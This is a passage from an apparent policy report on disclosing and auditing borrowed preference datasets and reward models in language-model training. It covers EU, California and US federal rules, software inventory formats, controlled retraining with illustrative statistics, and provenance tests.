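The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet other duties under the AI Act. Its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), includes a documentation form that comes closer to what an auditor needs. Companies that sign the Code must record the "methods and resources used to annotate data" and the models they used to generate synthetic data. A reward model that labelled preference pairs would arguably count as an annotation resource. Companies must also describe the main stages of training and what the model "is designed to optimise for", which would be a natural place to mention a reward model used in reinforcement learning.

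However, the recommended length for the whole answer about obtaining, selecting and annotating data is 300 words. Regulators see the answer only if they ask, and must keep it confidential. Businesses that build products on the model don't receive it automatically, though they can request further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The form also has an entry for "model dependencies", but it covers only models that the company modified or fine-tuned, so a separate reward model used in training doesn't fit there.

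Open-source models that meet the AI Act's conditions are exempt from the form unless regulators class them as posing systemic risk. Olmo 3's published data and checkpoints already provide far more information than the form requires.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary must include "the sources or owners of the datasets" and, for labelled data, "the types of labels used". The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers a preference dataset used for DPO.

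A developer could answer that second item with just "preference labels" and need not state who or what did the labelling. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. The law also covers only data that the developer used to train the system, so it probably excludes the preference pairs that another company used to train a reward model the developer downloaded. The developer may never have seen those pairs.

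According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI met the requirement by grouping the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader could not identify a borrowed preference dataset from these categories.

xAI is trying to have the law struck down. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, so the duty remained in force. The law sets no penalty, and the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

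### Federal purchasing rules

US agencies that buy language models follow Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-26-04. It implements an executive order requiring models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A Department of Energy (2026) letter passes the requirement on to the department's buyers. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

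The only documents that agencies must request are a few ordinary ones, such as the acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. For agencies that want more, the memorandum suggests further questions, two of which bear on borrowed parts. One concerns "any training or development that occurred outside the United States", and the other concerns changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

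Neither question clearly covers borrowed parts. If a company in Seattle trains its policy with a reward model from Beijing, the reward model was trained abroad but the policy was not. If Alibaba adjusted Qwen to satisfy Chinese regulators, an American company that trains on Qwen's answers could truthfully say it made no such adjustment, even if its own model picks up some of the effects.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, has proposed its own clause. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares two drafts. The March 2026 draft banned any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which could have excluded UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward. The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to use American-controlled language models as much as possible. It allowed incidental foreign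 components, including open-source ones, if they posed no security or foreign-control risk. It also explicitly exempted contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets.

The agency issued a final version before formal rulemaking, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It took effect on 19 October, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

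### Software inventory formats

Software companies already use standard file formats to list the parts of a program, mainly to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two best-known formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and both now cover AI models. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has entries for models and datasets and a "trainedOn" link between them. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, released in 2023. A model's CycloneDX entry can list its datasets, and a "pedigree" field can record the models it descends from.

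A developer could therefore record a preference dataset in either format and describe its labelling process in free text. A reward model can have its own entry, but its role is harder to record because neither of those versions has a standard link meaning "this model scored that model's answers". A developer would have to use a general link or a comment, which software searching thousands of inventories for one faulty reward model might miss. Adding a standard link would be a small and useful change. The formats only provide places to put information, though, and laws and contracts determine who must supply it.

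### The inventory

An audit should begin with an inventory of every preference dataset, reward model and model judge that affected the policy. The table lists the minimum details to record about each one, with a case where each detail mattered.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Argilla's correction changed about half of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback |
| Prompts | A reward model's opinions about countries may have no effect if no training prompt raises the subject |
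| Writers of the answers | Qwen wrote both answers in Olmo 3's Think pairs |
| Labellers and their instructions | LMArena's voters penalise refusals, while PKU-SafeRLHF's labels penalise compliance with harmful requests |
| Filters | Skywork dropped hard safety pairs that an early version of its reward model had ranked wrongly |
| Base model | Reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words differently after training on the same pairs |
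| Licence | Labelling contracts often forbid publication, so an auditor may have to inspect the data in confidence |

The inventory should show whether the base model was only pretrained or already instruction-tuned. It also needs to show how the developer used each part, including the value of β in any reinforcement learning.

Many entries will lead to further entries. Skywork-Reward leads to ArmoRM, and ArmoRM to UltraFeedback and then GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not published. The developer should follow the chain as far as the records go and write "unknown" where they stop. An "unknown" is more useful than a blank because it shows the auditor where testing has to replace records.

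### Access

Once auditors have the inventory, they need to be able to obtain scores from the reward model so they can probe it. They also need the preference data to search for patterns in the labels and estimate how often training covered a subject. Finally, they need the policy's weights to test its internal activity and calculate the probability of any answer, including ones the policy rarely gives.

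Checkpoints saved before and after each training stage help most in tracing a cause. If a political lean is already present before preference training, the borrowed reward model did not introduce it. Ryan and colleagues lacked such a checkpoint for Llama 2 Chat, whereas Goodfire had one for Olmo 3. Of the teams in Anthropic's blind audit, only the one limited to chatting with the model failed.

An auditor with the reward model and both checkpoints can start by correlating the reward model's scores for answers with the changes in those answers' log-probabilities. This test takes little compute, but the Starling study did not include it. A strong correlation on political prompts would suggest that the reward model's political preferences had an effect, but would not prove it, because another part of the training might have rewarded the same answers.

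### Controlled retraining

To find out whether a training component caused a change in a model, the developer or auditor has to train the model again. Suppose a developer mixes a borrowed preference dataset with several others. A controlled comparison would start from the checkpoint just before training on the mixture and train three versions with identical settings. One uses the full mixture, one leaves out the borrowed dataset, and one replaces it with an equal number of pairs from another source. All three should then go through any later training stages, since those could strengthen or erase the effect.

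An audit needs a substitute for the borrowed dataset because leaving the dataset out also reduces the amount of training. If any additional preference training produces a trait, an audit that only compared models trained with and without the borrowed dataset would wrongly attribute the trait to that dataset. For a reward model, a good substitute is one trained on the same preference pairs but built from a different base model, such as those Christian and colleagues have published.

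Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and other chance details, so two runs with the same data give slightly different models. In the invented results below, the auditor asks each model 1,000 political questions and records the percentage of answers that adopt one government's official line.

| Training | Five runs (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
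|---|---|---|---|
| With the borrowed dataset | 14.1, 12.6, 15.3, 13.2, 14.8 | 14.0 | 1.11 |
| With a substitute | 11.2, 12.9, 10.4, 12.1, 11.4 | 11.6 | 0.95 |
| Without either | 9.1, 10.3, 8.7, 9.9, 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.63 |

The borrowed dataset gives an average 2.4 points higher than the substitute. The standard error of that difference is

√( 1.11²/5 + 0.95²/5 ) ≈ 0.65

With so few runs, the 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors, or 1.5 points, so the true difference is probably between 0.9 and 3.9 points. A single run of each version could have misled the auditor, since the second run with the borrowed dataset scored 12.6% and the second with the substitute scored 12.9%.

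Training on the substitute also scores 2.1 points higher than training on neither dataset, again more than chance would explain. So a little under half of the total 4.5-point rise comes from what the two datasets have in common, possibly just the extra training. The other 2.4 points are specific to the borrowed dataset.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. A common rule of thumb for the runs needed per version is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)². If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting half a point takes about 64. Asking more questions may improve precision with less compute than adding runs. When the true rate is 14%, random sampling of 1,000 answers could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so much of the variation in the first row may be unrelated to training.

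The auditor should also decide in advance which traits to measure. Testing 20 traits that the dataset does not affect would produce about one false alarm on average at the usual 5% significance level.

### What retraining would cost

For a small open model, the computing is cheap. DPO takes roughly eight arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, six to train the policy and two to run the frozen starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model and 250,000 pairs of 2,000 tokens each would therefore need about

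8 × 8 billion × 0.5 billion = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A data-centre processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would finish one run in about 22 hours. Fifteen runs would take about 330 hours and cost about $1,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost nearly nine times as much. These figures leave out failed runs and the staff who write the questions and check the model judge. The staff would probably cost more than the computing.

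Reinforcement learning is more expensive because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, and repeating later stages adds to the cost. For the largest commercial models, 15 full runs are unrealistic. The developer could use a smaller model from the same family, but the result might not hold for the larger one. DPO, for example, increased harmful answers much more in some of Goodfire's models than in others. A sensible compromise is to run the full comparison on a small model, then train a larger one once with the part and once without it, to check that the effect has the same direction and a similar size.

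### Testing for undisclosed preference data

If the developer discloses nothing, an outsider can still test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. These membership tests usually rely on the model giving higher probabilities to text it has seen.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show how this can go wrong. They imagined a developer who secretly fine-tunes Qwen3-4B on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, but claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. On the standard test, data used in training should score lower than other data. The real conversations instead scored higher than the ChatGPT ones in every setting, for example 0.411 against 0.115 when the developer had paraphrased the real ones before training, so the test would have cleared the developer.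 Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the simplicity of ChatGPT's text, which a model can predict easily even if it hasn't seen it before.

Their own method uses only the model's outputs. It has the model generate samples with as little prompting as possible, then measures how closely they resemble the suspect dataset in meaning and wording. Telltale words such as "ChatDoctor" still appeared after paraphrasing and after the developer trained a second model on the first one's answers. The method beat earlier tests on medical and legal data.

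General preference datasets would be harder to trace. They cover a wide range of subjects, and a few popular models wrote most of the answers. A model whose style resembles UltraFeedback may have learned from one of many other datasets with answers by GPT-4 or Llama. A positive result would therefore narrow the source only to a group of similar datasets.

A fairer test compares pairs from the same source. The maker of a preference dataset could withhold 1,000 randomly chosen pairs before publishing the rest. If someone later trains a policy on the published pairs with DPO, the policy's implicit reward should favour the chosen answers more strongly on the published pairs than on the withheld ones. The two groups should differ only by chance if nobody used the dataset, so the auditor can set the rate of false alarms in advance. The test requires the probabilities that both the policy and its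 starting model give to each answer, which rules out most closed chatbots. It would also work less well with a borrowed reward model, because the policy never sees the pairs directly.

Even a low rate of false alarms can mislead when few models used the dataset. Suppose that 10% of models used it, and that a test detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one in 11 flags would be wrong.

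### Testing where a model came from

Lineage tests check whether one model descends from another. They work very well when the weights are public. Neural networks begin with random weights, so the internal units of two separately trained models would not be expected to line up. If they do, one model probably descends from the other, or both descend from a common ancestor. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this idea to calculate how likely a match would be by chance. They tested all 210 pairings of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

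An auditor who can see only a model's answers has weaker evidence. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared how often two models choose the same next token, using unrelated models as a baseline. Over more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, their method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 5–10% of the models it flagged were not derived. That error rate is low enough to justify asking a developer questions but too high to settle a dispute.

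These tests would miss most of the borrowing in the earlier cases. The Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3 from random starting weights, so a lineage test based on weights should show no relation to Qwen, even though Olmo 3 learned from Qwen's answers. A reward model likewise contributes none of its weights to the policy. Lineage tests are more useful on the reward model itself. An auditor who downloads one with no stated origin could find out whether it started from Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and would then know which inherited preferences to look for.

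### Objections and replies

Developers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. xAI told the court in January 2026 that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). On appeal, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The district judge had also been unconvinced, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that a few large companies control most of what the public can learn about these systems.

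The trade-secret argument is weak for borrowed parts. Naming a public reward model reveals that a developer found it useful, but rivals can already download it and test it themselves. A company's own labelling instructions and exact data mixture are more valuable, and confidential inspection suits them better than publication, though customers then have to trust the inspector.

PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told the GSA that the June draft placed unworkable obligations on developers of open-weight models. A developer who posts a model for anyone to download has no contract with the companies that later sell it to an agency, and may not know they exist. A university group may also be unable to trace every prompt in a dataset it downloaded. The company selling the finished product should therefore have most of the duty to disclose, and everyone else should be allowed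 to answer "unknown."

Openness already puts developers at a disadvantage. Outsiders found the safety regression in Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute had published everything they needed, and a closed model with the same fault would have attracted no criticism. Rules that exempt open developers from paperwork while requiring more from closed ones would reduce that disadvantage. The EU's Code of Practice does this to some extent, but AB 2013 has no general exemption for open models.

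Rules about foreign components may also lead regulators to rely on nationality instead of evidence. Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected that open-source AI might be excluded from federal contracts. A ban on foreign components would have excluded UltraFeedback, even though its labels came from GPT-4, an American model. Checking only who assembled a dataset would have let through the Olmo 3 pairs, although the Chinese model Qwen wrote many of the answers.

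A developer's country sometimes matters because its laws can require a model to give particular answers. The memorandum's question about changes made to comply with another government's regulations addresses this, and it applies equally to Chinese, European and any other foreign rules. The question would be more useful if it also covered the models that wrote, labelled or scored the training data. An answer of yes would then give the agency a reason to test the finished model on the subjects those regulations cover.
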